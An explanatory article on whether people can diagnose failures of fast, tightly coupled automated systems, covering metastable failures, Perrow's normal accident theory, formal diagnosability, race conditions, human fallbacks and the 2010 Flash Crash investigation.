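# Can people diagnose the failures of fast, complex automated systems?

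## What it means to diagnose a fast automated system

An automated system carries out a task without waiting for a person to approve each step. Stock exchanges, power grids, air traffic networks and cloud services (computing power and storage that companies rent over the internet) rely on such systems. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and take actions, are a newer kind. Most of these systems have many parts, often from different makers, that affect one another in seconds or less. A failure can therefore come from a combination of events that no designer planned for and no operator can watch directly.

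Diagnosis means finding the mechanism that led to a failure. Engineers do it to keep the failure from coming back, and operators sometimes have to do it while the damage is still growing. Organisations commonly automate a task and keep people in reserve in case the automation fails. How much protection those people provide depends partly on whether they can work out what has gone wrong.

### Fault, trigger and failure

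Suppose a chain of shops has a program that orders stock. Once a minute, the program checks the stock record for each product and orders 200 units from the warehouse if the record shows fewer than 100. The warehouse normally confirms the order within seconds, and the confirmation adds 200 units to the record. The next check shows enough stock, so the program doesn't order again.

The program does not account for orders that the warehouse has not yet confirmed. This is a *fault*, a defect or condition in a system that can make it fail. For years it does no harm, because confirmations always arrive before the next check. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call such a fault dormant. It becomes active when it produces an error, their word for a wrong internal state that may cause a failure.

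One morning a network problem delays every confirmation by half an hour. The delay is the *trigger*, the event that sets off a failure when a fault is already present. The record for coffee drops to 99 bags and the program orders 200. The record stays below 100 until the first confirmation arrives, so the program orders another 200 every minute, for a total of thirty orders and 6,000 bags. The *failure* begins with the second order, when the system stops doing what it was meant to do.

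A manager notices the orders piling up, switches off automatic ordering and cancels whatever has not shipped. This is *mitigation*, which stops or reduces the harm. The manager did not need to know why the orders had multiplied. *Diagnosis* comes later, when an engineer compares the order log with the confirmation times and sees how the delay and the missing check together caused the repeat orders. *Repair* removes the fault. The engineer changes the program to count goods on order as well as goods in stock.

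Fixing the network would also have ended the trouble that morning, but the fault would have remained until the next delay set it off again. In Google's podcast interview *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer*, Walcer uses a gas leak to distinguish a fault from its trigger. The leak can go on for hours until somebody flips a light switch and ignites the gas. Blaming the switch would mean mistaking the trigger for the fault, which is easy to do because the trigger is usually recent and visible, while the fault may be years old.

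A *metastable failure* is one that keeps itself going after its trigger is gone. Suppose the duplicate orders from hundreds of shops clog the warehouse's computer until it needs half an hour to confirm an order. Engineers fix the network, but the shops keep sending duplicates because the queue alone now delays the confirmations.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated the best-known kind of metastable failure, the retry storm, in which requests that aren't answered promptly are sent again. Their server could handle 35 requests per time step and received 30, and unanswered requests were resent every four steps. Some surges in demand passed harmlessly, but a severe enough one left a backlog that kept growing after demand returned to normal, because the server was spending its capacity on repeats of requests it had already served.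 Understanding this mechanism allowed the researchers to propose having the server process original requests before retries, which is better than the standard response of turning requests away.

Brooker (2021) quotes an earlier paper by Bronson and colleagues that places the root cause of failures like these in the feedback loop rather than the trigger, since many different triggers can lead to the same state. A *root cause analysis*, the organised search for a failure's causes, therefore ends too soon if it stops at the trigger. AI agents also make this mistake. In *SREGym* (2026), a set of test failures for agents that maintain cloud software, the agents reliably found the trigger of metastable failures but almost never found the hidden constraint that kept the failure going, because it gave no visible symptom. They occasionally ended the failure, but no agent identified how the trigger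 and constraint interacted.

How far back a diagnosis should go is partly a matter of judgement. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and "adjudged" implies that someone has to decide what counts as the cause. One engineer might locate the coffee fault in the missing check, another in the absence of any cap on daily orders, and both could be right. A reasonable test is whether people can learn from the explanation what would make the failure recur and what would prevent it.

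### Opacity, speed and tight coupling

*Opacity* is the degree to which the people responsible for a system cannot see or understand its inner workings. A related term, *observability*, is how well someone can work out a system's internal state from the records and signals it produces. The shop manager's screen shows that stock was low and orders were sent, which looks proper, but it doesn't show that confirmations are late. David Woods and John Allspaw (ACM Queue, 2019) point out that operators of internet services are always in this position to some degree. They see only representations of the running processes, such as dashboards and logs, and each person builds a somewhat different mental model from them. Opacity hampers diagnosis even when there is no hurry. If nobody recorded the confirmation times, the engineer may never find out what happened to the coffee.

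Speed hurts diagnosis in a different way, mainly while the failure is happening. If the program checked stock every millisecond, it would order 200,000 bags in the first second of the delay, before the manager could notice. But the mechanism would be the same, and with a good log the engineer could explain it just as easily the following week. Speed can also hurt the later investigation when the explanation depends on which of many near-simultaneous events came first. nelhage, a blogger who spent years as an engineer on infrastructure teams at the payments company Stripe, gives this as one of two reasons why failures in large networks of computers are hard to trace. Thousands of processes exchange messages in an effectively random order, and the precise order may matter. The other reason is the amount of code, most of it written by outsiders.

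*Tight coupling* is a design in which one part's failure spreads quickly to others, with little slack or time to intervene. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight coupling: processing cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and spare supplies or staff exist only where designers provided them. By contrast, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, credit the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake before it matters.

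In the shops, tight coupling would mean that the bank pays for each coffee order automatically. The account runs out of money, the bakery's payment bounces, and the bread stops coming. Someone who starts from the empty bread shelf has to work back through the bank and the coffee orders to a network delay. There are now more symptoms, and most appear far from the fault.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled but easy to understand. When part of it fails, people can see why but may be unable to do anything about it.

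Opacity, speed and tight coupling do the most harm together. Diagnosis during a failure helps only if people finish it and act on it before the harm is done. Opacity makes diagnosis slower, speed leaves less time for it, and tight coupling keeps changing the situation people are trying to explain. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who keep its services running, describes diagnosis as a cycle of forming hypotheses and testing them, sometimes by changing the live system and watching the result. Such a test can mislead. For example, switching on detailed logging may slow an already slow service further, and then nobody can tell whether the original problem or the logging is causing the delay. Tests are also riskier in a tightly coupled system because their side effects can spread.

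### Three questions about diagnosis

Asking whether people can understand the failures of complex systems runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same event.

One question is whether people can diagnose a failure in time to limit the harm. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures interacted, and the operators' instruments gave correct but misleading readings. According to Perrow, the operators followed their training and made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. This barely counts as a diagnosis in time. When a failure does its damage in seconds, nobody new has time to arrive and work out what is wrong.

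Another question is whether people can diagnose the failure afterwards, given months and full records. Success here is a matter of degree. The best proof of a cause is to reproduce the failure at will, but *Effective Troubleshooting* concedes that in live systems engineers can often find only probable causes. This is because the failure may occur only when several factors coincide or the system is already in a particular state, and deliberately causing a second outage may be unacceptable. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large, complex software after development are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

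People can very often restore service without a diagnosis, and experienced operators plan on it. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) recommends preparing actions that work against many kinds of outage, such as returning to the previous version of the software or moving traffic to another site. Most importantly, nobody has to understand the outage fully to use them. Dulac and colleagues make the same point with lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every cause of sinking. Google's handbook tells engineers to resist the urge to look for the root cause first, but also to save the logs.

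An operator still has to know what kind of failure is occurring, even without knowing its mechanism. Mace describes an operator who moves traffic away from a machine that is failing because of a bad software release, only to see the same errors half an hour later when the next machine receives the release. Restoring service without finding the cause can also become a habit that leaves the cause permanently unknown. At Stripe, nelhage tracked down a fair number of bugs but eventually wrote off many other failures as unsolved mysteries, and came to think it was a better use of time to make the whole system survive the loss of a part.

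In the coffee case, nobody diagnosed the failure in time, but the manager still stopped the harm, and the engineer explained the failure later. Evidence about whether people can do one of these things is weak evidence about whether they can do the others. Investigators may explain an accident convincingly a year later even if no operator could have reached that explanation during it, and operators may recover quickly without understanding the cause.

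### The jobs of a human fallback

A *human fallback* is a group of people whom an organisation keeps able to stop an automated system, do its work by hand, diagnose it or decide whether to restart it. Plans for human oversight often list the people but not which of these jobs they are to do, even though the jobs have quite different requirements.

Stopping the system takes little understanding, but it does require authority, a working control and someone who notices the problem in time. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "Big Red Button" for every risky change, a simple action chosen beforehand that undoes or halts it. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a change unplugged a desktop computer before the change could spread. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot be stopped safely.

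Doing the work by hand takes staff and practised skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this skill fades when automation does the daily work. The task must also be small and slow enough for people to do. Clerks can count bags of coffee and telephone the warehouse, but no number of clerks could match trades at the pace of a modern exchange.

Diagnosing takes records, time and knowledge of how the system works. Deciding when to restart a system depends on diagnosis much more than stopping it does. If the manager switches ordering back on at noon and confirmations are still late, the duplicates resume. If the failure is metastable, someone must also clear the backlog before restarting, even though the network has recovered. An organisation that is well prepared to stop a system can therefore lack anyone who can tell when it is safe to restart.

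Any fallback, human or mechanical, is also exposed to *common-mode failure*, in which a system and its backup fail from the same cause. A second copy of the ordering program would be useless as a backup because it would lack the same check. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had this concern, which began in its *Item C-13* with identical components under identical conditions and later grew to include plants that use the same sensors for both control and protection. In a 1999 notice, the NRC warned that shared causes can be a major source of failure in systems with many backups, and gave Three Mile Island as an example.

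People can also fail for the same reason as the machine. Clerks who take over the ordering but read the same out-of-date stock record will also order too much coffee, though more slowly. They are an independent backup only if they have another source of information, such as their own check of the storeroom.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show that some kinds of diagnosis are impossible or very hard under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. In experiments, researchers give many people the same planted fault and count how many find it, usually in a system much smaller than a power grid and with participants who know that something is wrong. In field studies, researchers follow engineers through a few real incidents at a time and can't control what breaks. Trials of diagnostic tools measure whether a tool helps with the faults the testers chose. Tests on AI systems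 also use planted faults, so researchers can check an explanation against the truth, which accident investigators can rarely do, but planted faults can't include kinds that nobody has thought of.

Accident investigations give the fullest accounts of real failures, but the published ones are a skewed sample. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, all severe enough for the companies to have published something. The reports followed no common format and many lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge what counted. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failure. Yet *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare source of failure overall, though a surprisingly common one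 in widely reported outages. Someone who read only published reports would think ordinary failures are larger and stranger than they are, because a failure like the surplus coffee would probably never appear in one.

Perrow also argues that if investigators find conditions A and B at the site of an accident, they blame A and B. Nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Those plants may have avoided an accident because they lacked some unrecognised condition C.

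## Theoretical reasons why failures resist diagnosis

### Perrow's argument

Perrow's theory of accidents is the best-known argument for doubting that people can understand a complex system while it is failing. He developed it from the Three Mile Island accident and set it out at length in *Normal Accidents* (1999; first published 1984).

Perrow's theory starts from the premise that parts fail, and it counts design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the surrounding environment as parts. None of them is perfect, so a large system always has some small failures. Most do little harm because designers expect them and provide backups.

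Small failures cause trouble when they combine in ways that nobody planned. Perrow calls a system's tendency to produce such combinations interactive complexity. One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck cut the ship open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, which caught fire. Nobody had designed a connection between the tank and the engine room, which just happened to be close together.

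Perrow then claims that operators cannot make sense of such a combination as it happens. They may be unable to see it, or may see it but not believe it, so they act on a more familiar explanation. At Three Mile Island, a faulty valve was letting cooling water escape. Emergency pumps forced more water in, and pressure rose in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the cooling system, while pressure in the reactor core fell. The operators worried about overfilling the tank and reduced the flow from the pumps, which left the core with less cooling. According to Perrow's article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the event mystified even the manufacturer's experts at the site.

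In a tightly coupled system, this confusion leads to an accident because the failure spreads while people are still acting on the wrong explanation. Perrow thinks extra safety devices do not solve this problem, because each one adds new interactions. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-mode failures on added complexity, much of which designers had introduced to prevent those same failures.

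Perrow therefore calls accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. He would abandon a system if the harm could be catastrophic and the coupling can't be loosened.

### The reply from high-reliability research

Some researchers accepted much of this description but disputed the conclusion. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on their time aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, rolling deck among live bombs and fuel. They judged that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. Yet the carriers performed very well, even though almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so and much of what they know is not written down.

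Rochlin and colleagues attributed the safety of flight operations on aircraft carriers to constant retraining and to long-serving petty officers who carry knowledge from ship to ship. They also found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a serious problem. The sailor doesn't have to ask a superior first and isn't punished for being wrong.

This partly answers Perrow's argument about accidents, but it is a weaker answer on diagnosis, because the sailor who halts the landings does not have to explain anything. Aircraft carriers show that a group can safely run a system that none of its members fully understands, at least where stopping is quick and fairly safe.

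The carriers may also have been an easier case than they looked. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a carrier in peacetime has slack because it can delay or divert aircraft. They argue that most of the systems in this research were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled by an engineer's definition. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the same line of research, concedes that the original studies covered subunits that did not necessarily represent their whole organisations.

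Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow just as strongly. They object that he rates whole industries for complexity and coupling, although designs within an industry differ a great deal, and that he defines both properties loosely. His ratings predict accident rates badly. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft are in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. They also complain that he rates manufacturing as safe when refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. This objection is less convincing, since Perrow's book discusses chemical plants at length as examples of complex interaction.

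Perrow acknowledges part of the problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, saying that he may have inferred an industry's coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, comparing his coupling ratings with accident rates can't disprove the theory, because the ratings already reflect how often accidents happened.

Perrow's later use of the term raises a similar difficulty. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he counts neither as a normal accident, because their managers had not tried hard to be safe. Nobody can apply that criterion until an accident has been investigated, and few organisations would then meet it. The theory is more useful for describing how an accident can confuse people than for predicting where accidents will happen.

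### Why mental models fall behind

Woods' theorem, named after David Woods, is a narrower claim about understanding that avoids the trouble with classifying industries. It holds that as a system grows more complex, "the accuracy of any single agent's own model of that system decreases rapidly". The wording comes from a 2017 report by SNAFUcatchers, a research consortium of Etsy, IBM, the trading company IEX and Ohio State University. Despite its name, the theorem is a generalisation from experience, with no proof and no stated rate of decline.

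Failures may resist diagnosis because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a diligent engineer could learn how every pair interacts. A hundred parts can form 4,950 pairs, so an engineer who understood 45 of them would understand less than one per cent. The number of larger combinations grows faster still. Other people also keep changing the parts, so some of what the engineer has learned is no longer true.

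In one of the SNAFUcatchers cases, engineers set up a single new server for testing, believing that this could not affect any other machine. But a default setting sent an incompatible version of Apache, a widely used web server program, to several hundred machines, where it failed to start. The monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so they went down too. The site stayed up because automatic updating happened to be broken on a few servers.

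Woods' theorem is about a single person's model. A team can know more than any of its members, as on the carriers, but only if the people with the relevant knowledge find each other in time.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had described a related limit in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety concerns regulators, meaning anything used to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose a regulator has four responses to twelve possible disturbances, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below three (twelve divided by four). It would need twelve responses to reduce that number to one.

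A panel of ten warning lights, each on or off, can show 1,024 patterns. If a plant can fail in 5,000 ways, some of those failures must look identical on the panel at any given moment, and no operator, however skilled, can tell them apart from that pattern alone.

Ashby's law sets a stricter requirement for diagnosis than for mitigation. The shop manager can respond to many different problems in the same way, by switching off automatic ordering, but an engineer can tell those problems apart only if each leaves a different record.

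### When two faults leave the same record

Control engineers have turned that requirement into an exact test. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the test to the early 1990s, when engineers at Ford and at Johnson Controls, which made heating and ventilation equipment, wanted to find faults in machines with few sensors. Meera Sampath and colleagues published the standard definition of diagnosability in 1995.

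The definition applies to a discrete-event system, which changes state through separate events such as "valve opens" or "order sent". Some events appear in the record and others, usually including the faults, do not. A fault is *diagnosable* if, within a bounded number of events after it occurs, every history that matches the record contains that fault.

Let s be any history that ends with the fault f, let t be any continuation of s, and let P be the operation that deletes the unrecorded events from a history. Then f is diagnosable if there is a single number n such that, for every s and every t with at least n events, every possible history ω with P(ω) = P(st) contains f. This standard is so strict that a fault can fail it even if the record reveals the fault in nearly every case.

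A small automaton, a model with a finite number of states, shows how diagnosis can fail. In it, a shop orders coffee from a warehouse, which dispatches the coffee and sends back a confirmation. Only the shop keeps a log, so the dispatch goes unrecorded. Between orders, one of two permanent faults may occur. Either the warehouse's receiving program crashes, so no order gets through, or the return link breaks, so the coffee goes out but the confirmation never arrives. In both cases the shop logs a timeout and orders again, so no one can tell from the log which fault occurred.

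| What has happened | Shop's log | Shop's log plus a scanner at the loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | order, confirmation, repeating | order, dispatch, confirmation, repeating |
| Receiving program crashed | order, timeout, repeating | order, timeout, repeating |
| Return link broken | order, timeout, repeating | order, dispatch, timeout, repeating |

An engineer who has only the shop's log can tell after one timeout that something is wrong, but can never tell which of the two faults is responsible, because both always produce the same record. The difference matters because one fault leaves the shop with no coffee and the other leaves it with far too much.

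A scanner that records each dispatch solves the problem. If the receiving program has crashed, the next recorded events are an order and then a timeout. If the link has broken, they are an order, a dispatch and then a timeout. Either fault can therefore be diagnosed within three events. A shop worker could get the same information as the scanner by phoning the warehouse to ask whether the coffee has left.

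Engineers can test whether a fault is diagnosable before anyone builds the system. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) describes the twin plant method, which runs two copies of the model side by side and keeps only the pairs of histories that leave the same record. If one copy can contain the fault while the other stays free of it indefinitely, the fault is not diagnosable. The number of state pairs to check grows only with the square of the number of states in the model.

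*Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) shows that the wait for an answer also has a limit. A diagnosable fault needs at most as many observations as there are states in the "observer", a second automaton that tracks every state the system could be in, given the record. With the scanner in place, the coffee system's observer has eight states, so the limit is eight observations, but the actual wait is three.

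These results are less reassuring for a large system, because the model can be enormous. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined states, and the twin plant squares that number. The method also covers only the faults included in the model. Lafortune and colleagues recall that building suitable models took significant effort even for the heating part of one ventilation system, with six components and two sensors. The method suited abrupt faults, such as a stuck valve, better than gradual ones, such as a drifting sensor.

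Whether people can tell two faults apart depends partly on what the designers chose to record. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) notes that designers often do not take diagnosability into account, and proposes designing a system's controls and its diagnosis together.

### Losing the order of events

In the coffee automaton, the log at least lists events in the right order. Systems made of many computers can lose that too.

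A *race condition* is a fault that makes a result depend on which of several processes acts first. Suppose the stock record shows 99 bags when the shop sells three and a delivery of 200 arrives. Each event starts a process that reads the record, calculates the new total and writes it back. The record should end at 296, but if both processes read 99 before either writes, it ends at 96 or 299, depending on which writes last. If it ends at 96, the delivery is missing from the record and the program orders more coffee.

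Two processes that each read and then write the same value can interleave in six ways, and four of those give a wrong answer. In practice the wrong ones are rare, because reading and writing take a tiny fraction of a second. The program may therefore run correctly for months and will probably run correctly again when an engineer tests it.

Examining such a fault can make it disappear. If the engineer pauses one process to inspect it, the other has time to finish, and the two no longer collide. In 1985 Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Tandem Computers, popularised the name "Heisenbug" for these faults, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Gray thought that most faults left in well-tested software were of this kind. Because they depend on a rare coincidence of timing, he concluded that restarting the program and trying again would usually work, but restarting also erases much of the evidence.

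When the processes run on different machines, engineers rely on timestamps to recover the order of events, but the machines' clocks differ. Suppose each of five machines has a clock that may be wrong by up to 5 milliseconds in either direction, so that two clocks can differ by up to 10 milliseconds. If each machine records one event and all five timestamps lie within less than 10 milliseconds of one another, the events could have happened in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. With ten events, there would be more than 3.6 million possible orders. Power systems have the same weakness, and investigators of the 2025 Iberian blackout had to work with data from unsynchronised recorders.

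Other information can recover much of the order. If three of the five events happened on one machine and two on another, and each machine kept its own events in sequence, only 10 of the 120 orders remain. A message also can't arrive before it is sent. If the second event on the first machine was sending a message, and the first event on the other machine was receiving it, only three orders remain. In 1978, Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, worked out this way of ordering events without accurate clocks. It works only if the machines' records show which received message matches which sent one.

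### Failures that outlast their triggers

Even a perfect timeline can mislead someone who expects the cause of a failure to still be present. Metastable failures, such as the retry storm that Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated, are the clearest example because they continue after their trigger is gone. Simple arithmetic shows why they persist.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers make 700. Each customer's program waits one second for an answer, ignores any answer that comes later, and tries up to three more times at one-second intervals. Normally every answer arrives within a second, so no program retries.

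Now the server freezes for three seconds. In the first second, 700 requests queue up. In the second, 700 new requests arrive along with 700 retries, and in the third, 2,100 requests arrive, including retries. When the server resumes, it has 4,200 requests to process, more than four seconds' work.

The trigger has gone, but every new request now waits longer than one second. Every customer's program therefore makes all four attempts, and 2,800 requests arrive each second. The server, running at full capacity, processes 1,000 a second, always too late for the answers to count, and the queue grows by 1,800 a second. The delay causes retries, which keep the delay going. A half-second freeze would not have started this cycle, because the server would have cleared the queue before any request timed out.

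Fixing whatever caused the freeze does nothing at this point. Because each request turns into four, demand would have to fall below 250 requests a second before the queue began to shrink, even though the server easily handled 700 before the freeze. Alternatively, the engineers can switch off the retries, which cuts arrivals to 700 a second and lets the server reduce the backlog by 300 a second. If the storm has lasted a minute, clearing the queue takes about six more minutes, unless the engineers also discard the queue.

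An engineer who arrives during the retry storm sees a healthy server with four times the usual traffic. The extra traffic is retries set off by the freeze, but it looks like a surge in customers. To identify the cause, the engineer needs a record that distinguishes first attempts from retries, and an earlier record that shows the freeze.

### How far the pessimistic conclusion reaches

Most of these arguments are about understanding a system before or during a failure, and apply much less to explaining the failure later. Perrow says that interactions are incomprehensible "for some critical period of time". In the same book, he writes that "patient accident reconstruction reveals the banality and triviality behind most catastrophes", which suggests he thought such failures could be explained afterward.

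His account of Three Mile Island even contains evidence that people had diagnosed the mechanism of the accident beforehand. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also throttled back their emergency pumps while a faulty valve let cooling water escape. Their reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the valve before the core was damaged. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and warned colleagues about the pumps. Separately, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company considering buying a similar reactor, wrote a memo describing the dangerous sequence in great detail. Neither warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

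Perrow replies that warnings like these stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the nuclear regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and operators could use the right one only if they already knew which kind of accident they were having. That is a fair point about operators in an emergency. But the mechanism was well within human understanding, and the obstacle Perrow describes was finding existing knowledge and passing it on, which organisations can get better at.

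An investigator also has a much smaller task than a designer, who has to anticipate every harmful interaction rather than explain one that has happened. A hundred parts can form 4,950 pairs, but most will be inconsistent with the record of that particular failure. If each test could rule out half of the remaining pairs, thirteen tests would be enough to find the pair responsible. Real tests rarely divide the possibilities so evenly, and some failures involve more than two parts, but investigators still don't have to check every possibility.

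Modular design shrinks the search further. Suppose the hundred parts form ten modules of ten, and modules affect one another only through one connecting part in each. Then there are 450 pairs within modules and 45 between connecting parts, or 495 in total, a tenth of the original number. In his 2012 essay, Perrow recommends modular systems because a failure in one module doesn't cascade through the rest and engineers can test each module separately. Leveson and colleagues add that designers can often remove a hazard, for instance by substituting a safer material, which makes a system safer without making it more complicated.

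Dividing a system into modules makes diagnosis easier only if the boundaries between them hold. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, oil crossed from one compartment to another through the seal around a shaft. In software, modules that look separate may share a network, a clock or a supplier. An investigator who trusts the design diagram will miss the interactions that Perrow worried about, so records of what the parts actually did, including the traces and replays that some tools provide, are more useful than the design on paper.

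Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that looking for a single root cause of such a failure is a mistake, because several faults must combine to cause it and none is sufficient alone. SNAFUcatchers, who cite Cook, reached the same view of the three incidents they examined. In each, several conditions had lain dormant for weeks or months until a minor event activated them.

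In one of those incidents, a server became so slow that simple commands took minutes. A separate program that processed its log messages was working only occasionally, so the messages backed up until the server could hardly write to its own log. This would normally have been only a nuisance, but the company had installed a tool that recorded every command, partly to help with later investigations. Each command hung while the tool waited to write its entry. The engineers did not consider a downstream problem until late in the incident, and stopping the log-processing program fixed the slowdown.

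Naming one of these conditions as the root cause would be arbitrary. The recording tool was working as intended, and so was the part of the server that held messages until the other program was ready. The formal theory of diagnosability is hard to apply here because it requires a definite fault event. The same arbitrariness is a reason to be careful with statistics on how often investigators "find the root cause".

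Cook's objection does not show that complex failures are inexplicable. The engineers explained this one by identifying several conditions and how they fitted together. Removing any one of those conditions would have prevented the incident, so they had a choice of repairs. They still had to choose well, because repairing only the log-processing program would leave the server exposed to the same failure whenever anything else stopped its log messages from getting through.

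## Reconstructing fast failures after the event

Official investigators have months to diagnose a failure, while operators have only minutes as it happens. Investigators can also call in experts and can often compel companies to hand over records. Investigations of a stock market crash, a blackout and an air traffic failure show how much these advantages help.

An investigation can reconstruct the sequence of a failure, meaning what happened and in what order. It can also prove a cause by showing that the failure would not have happened without some earlier event or condition, which lawyers call a "but-for" cause. Good records can establish the sequence directly. A cause is harder to prove because that requires showing what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

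An engineer can recreate the day a small program failed, but nobody can do the same with a stock market or a national grid. In the coffee case, the engineer copies the ordering program to a spare computer, feeds in the morning's records and gets thirty orders. When the engineer removes the network delay, the program sends one order. When the engineer restores the delay and adds the missing check, it again sends one. Those three runs prove that the delay and the missing check were both but-for causes.

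### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in about four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites some of the strangest prices. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, and Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

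The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. They had to collect records from many separate exchanges and firms, a difficulty the SEC later tried to remove with a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. They published their report on 30 September 2010, nearly five months after the crash, which had lasted minutes.

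Their explanation starts with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

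Under that rule, the speed of the sale depended entirely on how busy the market was. The program would finish selling its 75,000 contracts once the market had traded about 833,000, since 75,000 is 9 per cent of that total. This would take about five hours at 2,800 contracts a minute, but only twenty minutes at 42,000 a minute. On 6 May the sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the regulators found that the same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a method that, unlike this rule, took account of price and time.

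The volume was high partly because of high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. According to the joint report, these firms first bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster into a market with few buyers left who would keep the contracts.

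The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many automated traders stopped trading when prices moved too far. Some of the remaining orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, such as bids of one cent, so some Accenture shares traded at that price. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

At 2:45:28, before anyone understood what was happening, an automatic safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The contract had lost nearly 5 per cent in the previous three and a half minutes. Prices rebounded almost as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 the E-mini was back to its pre-crash level.

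Aldrich and colleagues found a possible reason for the recovery other than the pause, so the pause may not be a clear example of mitigation without diagnosis. At about the time the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the same index started reaching the public data feed later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a label marking them as delayed, as the rules required, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices they saw didn't agree, and returned once they could tell from the label why.

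The delay may equally have been a result of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that the pause may have been needed before the data could be corrected. The pause and the relabelling came so close together that nobody can tell from their timing which one turned prices around. Finding out would require another crash in which only one of them occurred.

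The cause of the fall is also in dispute. CME objected at once that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day. The objection is weak on its own, because most of that volume was traded outside the twenty minutes that mattered.

A more serious rival explanation appeared in April 2015, when the CFTC and the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. His large sell orders allegedly contributed to the crash by making other traders think many people wanted to sell. The joint report had not mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle what had caused the crash.

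Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation with much finer data than earlier academic studies had used. They bought CME's record of the order book, the list of all unfilled offers to buy and sell. The record covered ten price levels on each side, with every change timed to the millisecond. Most earlier studies had used only completed trades, and one had sampled the order book every 25 milliseconds.

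They did find a growing surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash. The surplus was deep in the order book, at prices far from those being traded, which is consistent with Sarao's conduct. But when they checked several days of data, they found little or no relationship between surpluses at that depth and later price falls, and any effect was minuscule. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data fitted the regulators' explanation of a huge sale carried out clumsily in an already nervous market.

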